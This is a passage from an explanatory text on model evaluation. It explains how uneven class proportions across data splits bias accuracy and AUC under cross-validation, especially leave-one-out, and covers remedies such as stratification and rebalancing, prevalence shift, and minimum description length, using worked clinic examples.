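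The difference is zero if the class proportions match or if the rule is equally accurate on both classes. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (2018) formally states the underlying assumption that class proportions differ between training and test data but the examples within each class have the same distribution. A rule fitted to the training half will usually be more accurate there on both classes, and this ordinary overfitting adds to the difference in the formula.

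Suppose the training half has 12 patients from class A and 8 from class B. At stage one, the researcher has a rule that is 70% accurate on both classes. At stage two, she tries a rule that is 90% accurate on class A but only 45% on class B.

| | Training half (12 A, 8 B) | Test half (8 A, 12 B) | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-one rule | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Stage-two rule | 72% | 63% | 67.5% |

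If she switches to the second rule, expected training accuracy rises by 2 points and expected test accuracy falls by 7. The second rule is 2.5 points worse on balanced data, so that much of the fall is a real loss. The other 4.5 points come from the shortage of class A patients in the test half. In the training half, the surplus of class A patients adds 4.5 points to the second rule's score, which more than offsets the real loss.

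The second rule's two-point advantage is less than one prediction out of twenty, so it would not always win. If the two rules make independent errors, the second classifies strictly more of the training half correctly about 48% of the time. That figure would be about 35% with an even split, and about 25% with 8 patients from class A and 12 from class B. The uneven split therefore makes a bad choice more likely.

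### Why the effect does not cancel out

For a rule written before the split, the difference averages zero over many splits, because class A is as likely to be over-represented in one half as in the other. But choosing a rule by its training accuracy favours rules that do well on whichever class is over-represented in the training half, so *p* − *q* and *a* − *b* tend to have the same sign and their product tends to be positive. Fitting can have the same effect, since many learning procedures favour the class that is more common in the training data.

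The extreme case is a majority classifier, which always predicts the most common class in the training set. It is right on all of that class and none of the other, so its training and test accuracy differ by the full *p* − *q*. On the clinic's forty patients it would average 56% in the training half and 44% in the test half, although its true accuracy on balanced data is 50%.

*A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) demonstrated this effect on the iris dataset, which contains 50 flowers from each of three species. Kohavi trained a majority classifier on a random two thirds of the flowers, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 500 times. Each species makes up a third of the data, so the classifier's accuracy should be 33.3%, but it averaged 27.68%.

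Kohavi's dissertation gives the figure as 27.68%; the 21.68% in one scanned copy of the paper is a misprint. Calculating from the probabilities of the possible splits gives almost the same figure as the dissertation. On average, the most common species in the training set accounts for about 36 of its 100 flowers, which leaves about 14 of that species among the 50 held out, or just under 28%.

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives a worse result, an accuracy of 0%. Removing one flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier always predicts one of the other two species and gets all 150 flowers wrong. Every fold has the same score, so the standard deviation across folds is also zero, and Kohavi points out that this makes the estimate look reassuringly precise.

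Raschka shows one split of the same data, with 38 Setosa, 28 Versicolor and 34 Virginica flowers in the training set and 12, 22 and 16 in the test set. Always predicting Setosa would score 38% on the training set and 24% on the test set. Setosa's share is about 5 points higher in the training set than in the full dataset, and about 9 points lower in the test set. The test set is half the size, so a difference of the same few flowers changes its percentages more.

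### Reversal within a fixed pool

The same reversal can happen with any pattern that holds for a fixed number of records in the whole dataset, like the earlier rules that were each right on 26 of the clinic's forty records. If a rule is right on 20 of the forty, and 15 of those are in the training half, it scores 75% (15 out of 20) there and 25% (5 out of 20) in the test half, even if the two halves have identical class proportions.

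A single rule of this kind has only about a 1 in 520 chance of getting 15 or more right in the training half. But if the researcher picks the best of a hundred such rules whose errors are unrelated, the winner averages 13.9 correct out of 20 in training, and so 6.1 in the test half. She would see accuracies of about 70% and 30%, and might conclude that her rule had learned a pattern that was reversed in new patients.

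The reversal disappears on an independently drawn test set, where a rule with a true accuracy of 50% averages 10 out of 20.

A higher training score forces a lower test score only when the rule's total number of correct predictions across both halves is fixed. A rule that always predicts the same class has a fixed total on any dataset with known class counts. The coin-flip rules in the earlier worked example have no fixed total. One that gets 15 right in the training half still averages 10 in the test half, for a total of 25 rather than 20. So before blaming a very low test score on the split, a researcher needs some reason to think the total was fixed.

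Experimental design can also fix a total. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a small brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To keep trial order from affecting the comparison, the experimenter puts A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the brain measurement does not depend on the condition and is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second. Both conditions then average 15, as intended.

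Now suppose the experimenter trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. If A came first in the held-out run, it came first in one of the three training runs and second in the other two. The classifier therefore learns to associate the higher reading with A. In the held-out run, B has the higher reading, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the cross-validated accuracy is 0%.

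Class proportions cannot be the cause here, because every training set has three trials of each condition and every test set has one of each. Trial order is balanced across the whole experiment but not within the training and test sets. Görgen and colleagues connect this with Kohavi's example, where class counts were balanced overall but not after the split.

Görgen and colleagues also tried two alternatives. Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50% accuracy on average, but no single experiment gives 50%. The accuracy is 0% with probability 3/8, 75% with probability 1/2 and 100% with probability 1/8. Holding out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives exactly 50% every time. The bias is usually less extreme in larger datasets, but they warn that it can still hide a real effect.

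### When the classes really are rarer in use

In all these examples, the training and test data come from the same source and differ only because of the split. Prevalence shift is a separate problem, in which a class is more or less common where the model will be used than in the data used to build it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on computer-aided detection of early cancer in the oesophagus, lists patient selection and seasonal variation among the common causes. A different split can't fix this, because the whole dataset has the wrong class proportions and even a stratified test set would reproduce them.

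The formula still works if *q* is the share of class A among future cases. In the clinic example, the second rule loses 2.5 points only if future patients are evenly divided between the classes. Its accuracy is 45% + 45% × *q*, which exceeds the first rule's 70% when class A makes up more than five ninths (about 56%) of patients. If the treatment will work for 60% of future patients, the second rule is the better choice, but someone relying on a balanced test set would choose the first.

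*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied the problem using 30 medical image classification tasks. One of its illustrations has a classifier with a sensitivity (accuracy on diseased cases) of 80% and a specificity (accuracy on healthy cases) of 90%. These two figures describe the classifier itself and stay the same when the disease becomes rarer, but other scores change:

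| | Disease in half the cases | Disease in a tenth of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 89% | 47% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Accuracy improves because the classifier does better on healthy cases, which are now more common, but most of its positive predictions are now false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between predicted and actual classes. Changing only the class proportions lowers it by a fifth in this example, although *Impact of Biases in Big Data* describes it as insensitive to class imbalance.

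*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends first estimating how common each class will be in use. The developer then uses that estimate to recalibrate the classifier's predicted probabilities, adjust the rule that turns them into decisions, and compute the validation scores. This assumes that the cases within each class stay the same. If a disease is rarer in a screening programme partly because the cases there are milder, sensitivity may fall, and correcting for the class proportions will not be enough.

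### Checking the split

The quickest check is to score the majority classifier on both halves. In the 12-to-8 split, always predicting class A scores 60% in training and 40% in the test half. Under the formula's assumptions, another rule's accuracy shifts by that 20-point difference multiplied by *a* − *b*, which is at most 1, so class proportions can explain a drop of at most 20 points. The accuracy of the clinic's final tree fell from 95% to 55%, so a split this uneven could account for at most half of that drop.

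The baseline also helps when one class is rare. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct an example with test sets of 18 cases, of which three on average are positive. Over 20 random splits, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%. They note that a favourable split might contain only one positive case. Always predicting "negative" on that split would score 17 out of 18, or 94.4%, so the highest accuracy in the range could come from a model that never detects a positive case.

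Another check is to report accuracy separately for each class. In the clinic example, the second rule is 90% accurate on class A and 45% on class B, and neither figure changes much between the halves. A large fall within both classes would need an explanation other than the class proportions, such as overfitting or chance.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, (*a* + *b*)/2 for two classes, so it does not depend on *p* or *q*. The first rule's expected balanced accuracy is 70% in both halves and the second's is 67.5%, so selecting on balanced accuracy would, on average, favour the better rule.

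Balanced accuracy can be noisy because it gives each class equal weight, even when one has very few examples. In a test set with a single positive case, that one prediction changes the score by 50 percentage points. Balanced accuracy may also assume the wrong class balance. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that ordinary accuracy assumes the class balance of the evaluation data, while balanced accuracy amounts to evaluating on an evenly balanced dataset. A researcher who expects a different balance in use can weight the accuracy within each class by that class's expected share.

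Checking class counts will not reveal an imbalance in another variable, such as trial order. To detect one, Görgen and colleagues suggest running the whole analysis with the suspect variable in place of the real measurements. In their example, a classifier given only the trial number also scores 0%, which identifies trial order as the cause. The experimenter could have run this check before collecting any data.

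### Stratifying and repeating the split

A stratified split keeps the class proportions as equal as possible across the parts. In the clinic example, the researcher would shuffle each class separately and put ten patients from each class in each half. Then *p* equals *q*, and the difference due to class proportions disappears. Raschka recommends stratifying routinely, though he adds that an ordinary random split is rarely a serious problem with a large, balanced dataset. With a small, imbalanced dataset, a random split may leave no examples of the rare class in the test set.

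Kohavi compared stratified and ordinary cross-validation in more than half a million runs of two learning algorithms on real datasets. Ordinary cross-validation tended to underestimate accuracy, especially with few folds, and stratifying reduced this bias. For example, stratifying raised the estimate on a dataset of vehicle shapes by 2.8 points with two folds and 1.9 points with five. He recommended ten-fold stratified cross-validation for choosing a model. However, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) found in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that scores based on ranking stay biased when the folds can match the class proportions only approximately.

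Stratifying leaves most of the noise in a small test set. Suppose the second rule is right on 18 of the clinic's 20 class A patients and 9 of the 20 in class B. With ordinary random splits, the difference between its training and test accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points. With stratified splits it is still about 13, because the patients the rule gets wrong within each class can be divided unevenly between the two halves. For the first rule, which is equally accurate on both classes, stratifying makes almost no difference. Stratifying mainly helps by removing a systematic advantage for rules that favour whichever class is over-represented in training.

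Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on one random division. In Baygin and colleagues' constructed example, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across 20 unstratified test sets and 1.2 points across 20 repeats of stratified five-fold cross-validation. Stratification explains only part of the difference, because each repeat of cross-validation scores all the cases, while each unstratified test set contains only 18. The repeats also reuse the same cases, so the smaller spread doesn't prove that the estimate is closer to the true accuracy.

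Repeating the split does not by itself remove the bias. Kohavi's 27.68% was already an average over 500 splits. In each split, the majority classifier predicted whichever class was most common in the training set, and that class was always underrepresented in the test set. Researchers who average over many splits should therefore stratify each one.

Current practice mostly follows this advice. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies of methods for imbalanced data, many of them related to SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare class. Stratified cross-validation was the norm, and 43 of the studies averaged over repeated splits. But none used DOB-SCV, a stricter scheme that an earlier review had recommended. DOB-SCV places similar examples from the same class in different folds, so the folds match in features as well as class counts.

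## Cross-validation when every fold shifts the class proportions

Leave-one-out cross-validation can't be stratified, because a fold with one patient can't contain both classes. Holding out a patient always makes that patient's class slightly rarer in the training set, which is why Kohavi's majority classifier got every iris flower wrong. Accuracy rarely suffers much unless the classes are balanced and the features barely separate them. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which medical researchers often use alongside accuracy, can suffer at any class balance.

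Leave-one-out is still popular for small samples. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), a paper on predicting whether people want a room warmer or cooler, describes a general consensus for using it when computing time allows. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) gives one reason: leave-one-out adds no noise from random splitting, and its score often varies less than scores from larger folds.

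### Scoring a ranking

Most classifiers first compute a number for each example, such as the probability that a treatment will work, and then apply a cut-off. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how the share of positives detected and the share of false alarms change as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive example gets a higher output than a random negative one:

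AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives).

Suppose three positive patients have outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative patients have 0.5 and 0.2. The positive patient has the higher output in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, random outputs average 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0. If one model produces all the outputs, the AUC does not depend on how common each class is.

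Leave-one-out holds out one patient at a time, so no fold contains the pair of patients needed to compute an AUC. The researcher has to pool the outputs from every fold into one ranking, and the clinic's forty patients would then be ranked on outputs from forty different models. With larger folds, she can either pool the outputs or compute an AUC in each fold and average them.

### Why pooled outputs rank examples wrongly

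Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, showed that pooling can push the AUC far below its true value. Their explanation starts from Bayes' theorem. For a patient with measurements *x*,

log [ P(A given *x*) / P(B given *x*) ] = log [ *f*_A(*x*) / *f*_B(*x*) ] + log ( π_A / π_B ).

Here *f*_A(*x*) measures how common those measurements are within class A, and π_A is class A's share of the training set. The last term, called the prior term, is the same for every patient a given model scores. Some classifiers calculate it explicitly, and many others include something like it indirectly.

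Adding the same number to every output within a fold does not change their order. But the prior term differs between folds, and it shifts the outputs in the wrong direction. When a training set has a surplus of class A, the prior term raises the outputs of all the patients held out from it, even though fewer of them than usual belong to class A. When the measurements carry little information, the term that depends on them is close to zero, so the prior term largely determines the ranking.

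Suppose the clinic's researcher uses ten folds of four patients, and the measurements are worthless. One fold contains three patients from class A and one from class B, so its training set has 17 from A and 19 from B, and the prior term is log(17/19), or −0.11. Another fold has the opposite mix and a prior term of +0.11. Pooling these two folds gives 16 pairs of one A patient and one B patient. One pair is in the right order, six are tied and nine are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.25 when it should be 0.5.

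Parker and colleagues ran simulations with 30 examples and a feature that had the same distribution in both classes. Pooled AUCs from unstratified ten-fold cross-validation were well below 0.5 at every class balance, and could fall below 0.3. The bias was larger for unbalanced classes. Averaging the AUC over the folds gave the correct value, 0.5. Stratifying removed most of the bias from the pooled AUCs. Some remained because a fold of three examples can't contain equal numbers of two classes.

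Parker and colleagues then trained support vector machines on random subsamples of various sizes from a breast cancer dataset with measurements of 5,952 genes from 98 patients. In 52 of these patients, the cancer had spread within five years. Pooled AUCs from leave-one-out and unstratified ten-fold cross-validation were substantially lower than those from versions that kept the class proportions constant. AUCs averaged over the folds showed no such difference.

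They also shuffled the patients' labels, which made the correct AUC 0.5. Leave-one-out and unstratified cross-validation scored below that. For one kind of support vector machine, the bias at a sample size of 50 was larger than the standard error of the AUC, which was about 0.08. But on the real labels, the bias for a linear support vector machine at the same sample size was much smaller than the standard error. So the bias can be severe when there is little to learn, but it isn't always larger than the ordinary noise.

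### One patient is enough

Austin and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint later appeared in *Science Advances*, worked out the leave-one-out case exactly. Code class A as 1 and class B as 0, and let μ be the average label of all *N* patients. When patient *j*, with label *y*ⱼ, is held out, the average label in the training set is

μ₋ⱼ = (*N*μ − *y*ⱼ) / (*N* − 1).

For the clinic's forty patients, the training average is 19/39 (0.487) if the held-out patient belongs to class A and 20/39 (0.513) if the patient belongs to class B. The held-out label can therefore be inferred from the training average.

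A dummy model that ignores the measurements and outputs minus the training average gives every class A patient −0.487 and every class B patient −0.513. Every class A patient therefore ranks above every class B patient, so the dummy gets a perfect AUC of 1 on any dataset. A dummy that outputs the training average gets an AUC of 0.

Real classifiers behave more like the second dummy, because they tend to predict something close to the training average when the features are only weakly predictive. Austin and colleagues tested three classifiers with leave-one-out on random data, where the correct AUC is 0.5. Regularised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48, probably because their outputs varied more from patient to patient.

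The logistic regression datasets had at least 250 examples, so removing one changed the class proportions by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Even this small change is enough to reverse a ranking, because the AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, however small the differences between them.

To correct the bias, Austin and colleagues propose rebalanced leave-one-out, which removes one random training example of the opposite class for each held-out example. In the clinic, every training set would then have 19 patients from each class, so its average label would always be 0.5. Parker and colleagues proposed the same correction in 2007, calling it "balanced leave-one-out", though the 2024 preprint does not cite them. On random data, rebalancing brought the average AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5.

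Austin and colleagues also compared the two methods on 49 real datasets, each cut down to 50 examples. The median AUC of regularised logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with rebalancing. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, while none was below 0.4 after rebalancing. The AUC changed very little on datasets that were easy to classify.

The changes were smaller in four published medical analyses that they re-ran, where rebalancing raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. These are corrections to the score. A model with fixed settings, fitted to all the patients, would be the same however the researcher evaluated it.

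### How the bias affects the choice of model

If the researcher uses the AUC to choose the model's settings, bias in the AUC can change which settings are chosen. Cawley and Talbot argue that a bias in a selection score does no harm if it is the same for every candidate. This bias varies between candidates and is largest for strongly regularised models, whose outputs stay closest to the training average.

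Suppose a blood test is positive for 14 of the clinic's 20 class A patients and 6 of the 20 in class B. A model's output starts at class A's share of the training set, then moves up by a fixed amount if the test is positive and down by the same amount if it is negative. Stronger regularisation makes this adjustment smaller. The size of the adjustment doesn't affect how a single model ranks the patients, so the correct AUC is always 0.70.

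| Adjustment for the blood test | AUC with leave-one-out | AUC with rebalanced leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (weak regularisation) | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 (strong regularisation) | 0 | 0.70 |

With the small adjustment, the highest output for any class A patient is 0.497 and the lowest for any class B patient is 0.503, so every pair is in the wrong order. With the larger adjustment, a pair is in the right order only if the blood test is right about both patients. Pairs with the same test result should be ties, but the shift in the training average puts the class B patient ahead. A measurement with many possible values would produce fewer ties, so the weakly regularised model's ranking score would usually drop less than it does here. With either kind of measurement, a researcher tuning by leave-one-out would choose weak regularisation, even though both settings rank patients equally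 well.

Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in simulations of logistic regression, reported in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*. In the worst case, the leave-one-out AUC was 0.274 too low for strongly regularised (ridge) logistic regression. The bias was about a quarter as large without that regularisation.

They also give an example with real data, predicting diabetes in 198 people from their sex and waist-hip ratio. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.468 for ridge regression and 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression. The other validation methods they tried gave the two models similar AUCs. A researcher who relied on leave-one-out would have rejected ridge regression as worse than guessing.

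Austin and colleagues examined tuning in one of the published medical analyses, a logistic regression that used two measurements of patients' T cells (a type of immune cell) to predict harmful side effects of immune therapy for melanoma. They tried 13 regularisation strengths. Ordinary leave-one-out gave its highest AUC at strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and rebalanced leave-one-out at strengths from 10² to 10⁵, at least ten thousand times stronger. At some of these stronger settings, ordinary leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0 while rebalanced leave-one-out gave its highest AUC.

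The best AUC was 0.817 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.845 with rebalancing. Much of that difference probably comes from fairer scoring, since the originally published model reached 0.833 when Austin and colleagues rebalanced its evaluation. There was also no separate test set to check whether the more regularised model would do better on new patients. The example is good evidence that leave-one-out can change which setting a researcher picks, but weaker evidence about how much this reduces accuracy.

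The bias can also change which learning method is chosen. In one of Parker and colleagues' simulations, ordinary cross-validation ranked one support vector machine below another over a range of class proportions, but the lower-ranked one was clearly better once they removed the bias. A classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class average has no prior term, so the bias doesn't affect it and it can look better than it should compared with classifiers that have one.

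Nested cross-validation keeps the held-out patient's label from influencing the choice of settings, but holding out that patient still shifts the class proportions in the training set. When Austin and colleagues used leave-one-out as the outer layer on random data, the AUC stayed below 0.5, whether the inner layer used leave-one-out or five folds. With a rebalanced outer layer, it was about 0.5. On the immune therapy data, rebalancing raised the nested AUCs from 0.815 to 0.838 and from 0.819 to 0.835.

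### Ways to remove the bias

Parker and colleagues recommend computing the AUC separately in each fold and averaging the results. One model produces all the outputs in a fold, so the prior term can't affect their order. Every fold needs at least one example of each class, which rules out leave-one-out. With 40 patients, four of them positive, there can be at most four folds. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, add that the averaged AUC varies a lot from sample to sample when datasets are small.

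A researcher who pools outputs can use stratified folds instead, but only if every fold matches the overall class proportions exactly. Austin and colleagues tested folds of five examples on random data. When one class made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the examples, an exact match was possible and the AUC averaged 0.50. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, it was impossible and the AUCs were all below 0.45. The clinic's balanced set of forty can be stratified exactly with ten folds of four, but not with eight folds of five.

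Rebalanced leave-one-out works for any class proportions, but it removes one randomly chosen training example per fold, so the score may vary slightly between runs. The same idea extends to larger folds. With 50 examples of each class and folds of five, Austin and colleagues would train each model on 47 examples of each class, or 94 of the 95 available.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one positive and one negative example and checks whether a model trained on the rest ranks the positive higher. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) recommended it for small biological datasets. Every training set has the same class counts, and the method never compares outputs from different models. It therefore also avoids a milder problem with pooling. Parker and colleagues describe how random differences between the models fitted in each fold add noise to the pooled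 ranking and pull the AUC towards 0.5, even when the class proportions are constant.

Leave-pair-out takes more computation. The clinic's forty patients form 400 pairs with one patient from each class, so it would take 400 fits instead of 40. It also doesn't produce an overall ranking, which a researcher needs to draw the ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues produce one by holding out every possible pair, including pairs from the same class, and ranking each example by the number of pairs in which it scores higher. This would take 780 fits for the clinic.

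*Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* compared several methods on two clinical datasets. Leave-one-out AUCs were biased on both datasets, while leave-pair-out, ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times, and the bootstrap were unbiased on both and had similar errors. Geroldinger and colleagues also found too little difference between the alternatives to call one the best.

It is riskier to adjust the outputs afterwards, whether by subtracting the training average or by rescaling them using the model's predictions on its own training set. Rescaling worked for logistic regression on random data. But for a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example, Austin and colleagues found AUCs above 0.8 when one class was rare, although the correct value was still 0.5. Before rescaling, this classifier outputs only 0 or 1, so there are many ties. The training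 average is slightly lower when a positive is held out, so subtracting it leaks the label and breaks those ties in favor of the positives.

A researcher can test her procedure by shuffling the labels many times and running the whole evaluation each time, as Parker and colleagues did. If the average AUC is clearly above or below 0.5, the procedure is biased.

### How much it matters for Bayesian model comparison

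Bayesian statisticians often compare models by leave-one-out, but usually with the log score, the probability-based measure that Piironen and Vehtari used. In December 2025, a user of the forum for Stan, a Bayesian modelling program, asked what Austin and colleagues' results meant for this practice. One respondent, drawing on experience rather than extensive simulations, said the bias had long been known and was stronger for yes/no decisions than for smooth scores such as the log score. The respondent added that two models fitted to the same data are likely to have similar biases, so the difference between their log scores should be affected even less.

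The clinic gives a rough check. Suppose a model has learned nothing and predicts class A's share of its training set for every held-out patient:

| Score | Predicting 50% for everyone | Predicting the training share, with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% (ties broken at random) | 0% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| Average log score (higher is better) | −0.693 | −0.719 |

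The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. It barely changes, which fits Geroldinger and colleagues' finding that leave-one-out estimates it with almost no bias. The log score drops by 0.026 per patient, or about 1 in total. For balanced classes, the total drop stays close to 1 at any sample size because the drop per patient shrinks as the number of patients grows. In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) treats a difference of less than 4 in the total log score as small, so even if the drop affected only one of two models, it would rarely decide the comparison.

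In an earlier blog post, *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), Vehtari argued that statisticians overvalue unbiasedness. The bias of cross-validation is often negligible beside its variance, and correcting it can add enough variance to outweigh the reduction in bias. That argument is reasonable for the log score, but not for leave-one-out AUC, which the bias can lower from 0.5 to 0. According to the reply on the Stan forum, balancing may help researchers who use accuracy or AUC. Vehtari recommends the log score for comparing models in general, but the software package described in the FAQ can also compute leave-one-out accuracy and balanced accuracy. Researchers who select models on either of those are less protected from the bias.

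## Minimum description length: counting the cost of describing the model

Validation sets and cross-validation test a model on examples kept out of the fitting, while minimum description length (MDL) uses all the data for fitting. MDL scores a model by the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write down both the model and the data, so a researcher can justify a more complicated model only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

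Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain the idea with an imaginary message. Two people have the same table of measurements, but only the sender knows each patient's outcome. They agree on a code in advance, and the sender then tries to convey the outcomes in as few bits as possible. She could list them at one bit each. Or she could name a prediction rule and then say which patients it gets wrong. The length of this two-part message is

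bits to state the model + bits to state the data given the model.

MDL selects the model with the shortest total description length. Specifying one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, and more generally, encoding an event with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. The totals don't have to be whole numbers because nobody actually sends the message.

### The worked example in bits

Suppose the useful rule from the earlier example gets 14 of the 20 training examples right, and the researcher compares it with the hundred coin-flip rules. She needs one bit to record whether she is using her starting rule or a rival, and if it is a rival, another log₂(100) = 6.64 bits to identify which one. The number of errors can be anything from 0 to 20, so recording it takes log₂(21) = 4.39 bits. Identifying which examples the rule gets wrong takes another log₂ C(20, errors) bits.

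| Rule | Correct (of 20) | Bits to name the rule | Bits to describe its errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 14 | 1.00 | 19.63 | 20.6 |
| A rival | 16 | 7.64 | 16.63 | 24.3 |
| A rival | 17 | 7.64 | 14.55 | 22.2 |
| A rival | 18 | 7.64 | 11.96 | 19.6 |

A rival therefore needs 18 correct to replace the starting rule. The best of a hundred coin-flip rules gets that many only about 2% of the time. When the researcher selected on training accuracy, 15 correct was enough, and the best rival got at least that many in about 88% of repeats.

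The starting rule won't always score 14. Averaged over all its possible scores, a coin-flip rule replaces it about 3.5% of the time instead of 66%, and the chosen rule's expected accuracy on new data is 69% instead of 57%. (This leaves out rivals that are nearly always wrong. They also have short descriptions, because the few examples they get right are quick to list.)

Listing the 20 labels outright takes 20 bits, which is less than the 20.6 bits for the starting rule, so by this count twenty examples do not justify even the useful rule. But a complete code would also have to indicate that a plain list follows. If indicating "starting rule", "rival" or "plain list" takes log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, the list comes to 21.6 bits and the starting rule to 21.2. A difference of less than a bit depends on details like this, so it means little. With 40 examples and the same 70% correct, the starting rule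 takes 38.7 bits under the original code, against 40 for the list, and with 100 examples it takes 92.3 against 100.

### Why luck rarely shortens a description

There are only 2^*m* different messages of *m* bits, which means few sets of labels can have short messages. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grünwald, 2000) uses this to show that any fixed code shortens a random sequence by *k* bits with probability below 2^−*k*. *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (Nannen, 2010) calculates that less than 0.1% of sequences can be shortened by more than ten bits.

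This limit covers every rule the code can name at once, so it needs no separate correction for the number of candidates. It can be much higher than the actual chance. A rival with 19 correct takes 16.4 bits in total, 3.6 fewer than the list. The limit on the chance of a saving that large with random labels is 8%, but the best of a hundred coin-flip rules gets 19 or more right only 0.2% of the time.

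The researcher must fix the code before she sees the labels. Otherwise she could give the labels she observed a one-bit name and "compress" them perfectly. A more likely mistake is to try a hundred rivals, keep the best and write the code as if it had been the only one. Naming it would then take one bit, and a rival with 15 correct would win with a total of 19.3 bits. The name must instead be long enough to distinguish the chosen rule from the 99 she discarded.

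In staged selection, the number of bits needed to describe her choice depends on how many combinations she could have reached, as in Langford and Blum's bound. Identifying one of the 200 combinations of measurements, rules and settings in the earlier example takes log₂(200) = 7.64 bits.

A code is legitimate only if the imaginary receiver can look up rule number 73 without knowing any outcomes. He can't do this if the researcher invented that rule because of the patients her earlier rules got wrong. The list of rules can be endless, as long as later rules get longer names. For example, if the name of rule *k* is log₂(*k*(*k* + 1)) bits long, the first rule's name takes 1 bit and the hundredth's takes 13.3.

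Finding the shortest description can still be hard when the code is fixed. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* points out that a search through ever shorter descriptions may get stuck, and that the researcher may not know whether she has reached the shortest one.

The same accounting reveals overfitting in the screened regressions and gene classifiers from earlier. Naming one of 2,000 genes takes 11 bits. With a gene that matches 17 of 20 diagnoses, the total is 25.5 bits, which is longer than a plain list of the diagnoses. Only a gene that matched at least 19 would give a shorter description than the list.

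*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes a code for regressions that uses log₂(*m* + 1) + log₂ C(*m*, *k*) bits to name the *k* of *m* variables in a model. In the printed run of Freedman's experiment, 19 of 50 noise variables survived screening, and naming them takes 50.5 bits. Stating their weights takes very roughly another 63 bits, at ½ log₂(100) bits each. The fit's R-squared of 0.402 shortens the description of the 100 outcomes by only 37 bits. A model with no variables has a total description about 70 bits shorter, even though the F test gave the refit a p-value of 0.0006.

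### From two-part codes to refined MDL

Chris Wallace and David Boulton published the first practical version of this idea in 1968, for sorting data into classes. It grew into the minimum message length (MML) principle, which is closely related to MDL and explicitly Bayesian. Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, using two-part codes. Both are narrower versions of an earlier idea, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. No general procedure can calculate that length. It also varies with the programming language by up to a constant, which can outweigh everything else when the dataset is small.

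Two-part codes are awkward for models with continuous parameters, because the sender must decide how many decimal places of each parameter to send. Refined MDL avoids this by giving each family of models a single probability distribution over possible datasets. Grünwald and Roos describe the normalised maximum likelihood distribution as perhaps the most fundamental choice. In its simplest form it is

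P(data) is the probability of the data under the best-fitting model in the family, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every dataset that could have occurred, refitting the model to each one.

The logarithm of the denominator measures the family's complexity. A family flexible enough to fit any labels has a large denominator, so a good fit to the actual labels counts for little. When the only parameter is a rule's error rate and there are 20 examples, the complexity is about 2.7 bits. Describing the errors in the worked example this way gives totals of 21.3 bits for the starting rule, 22.5 for a rival with 17 correct and 19.7 for one with 18. A rival therefore still needs 18 correct to give a shorter total than the starting rule.

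For many standard families with *k* parameters, the complexity is roughly (*k*/2) log₂ *n* plus a constant, where *n* is the number of examples. When *n* is small, the constant can matter as much as the first term, so the first term alone is unreliable for the datasets where overfitting is worst.

Grünwald and Roos argue that this approach inherently prevents overfitting, because the probabilities of all datasets must add up to 1, so a model family can't assign a high probability to every dataset. They concede that this argument alone doesn't show that the approach is a good way to avoid overfitting, so they also rely on other evidence, including proofs that MDL methods usually approach the right answer as data accumulate.

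### Decision trees that must pay for their questions

Quinlan and Rivest applied two-part codes to decision trees, the kind of model the clinic's researcher ended up with. In their code, the sender states the shape of the tree, the question at each branch and the default class at each leaf, then lists the exceptions within each leaf.

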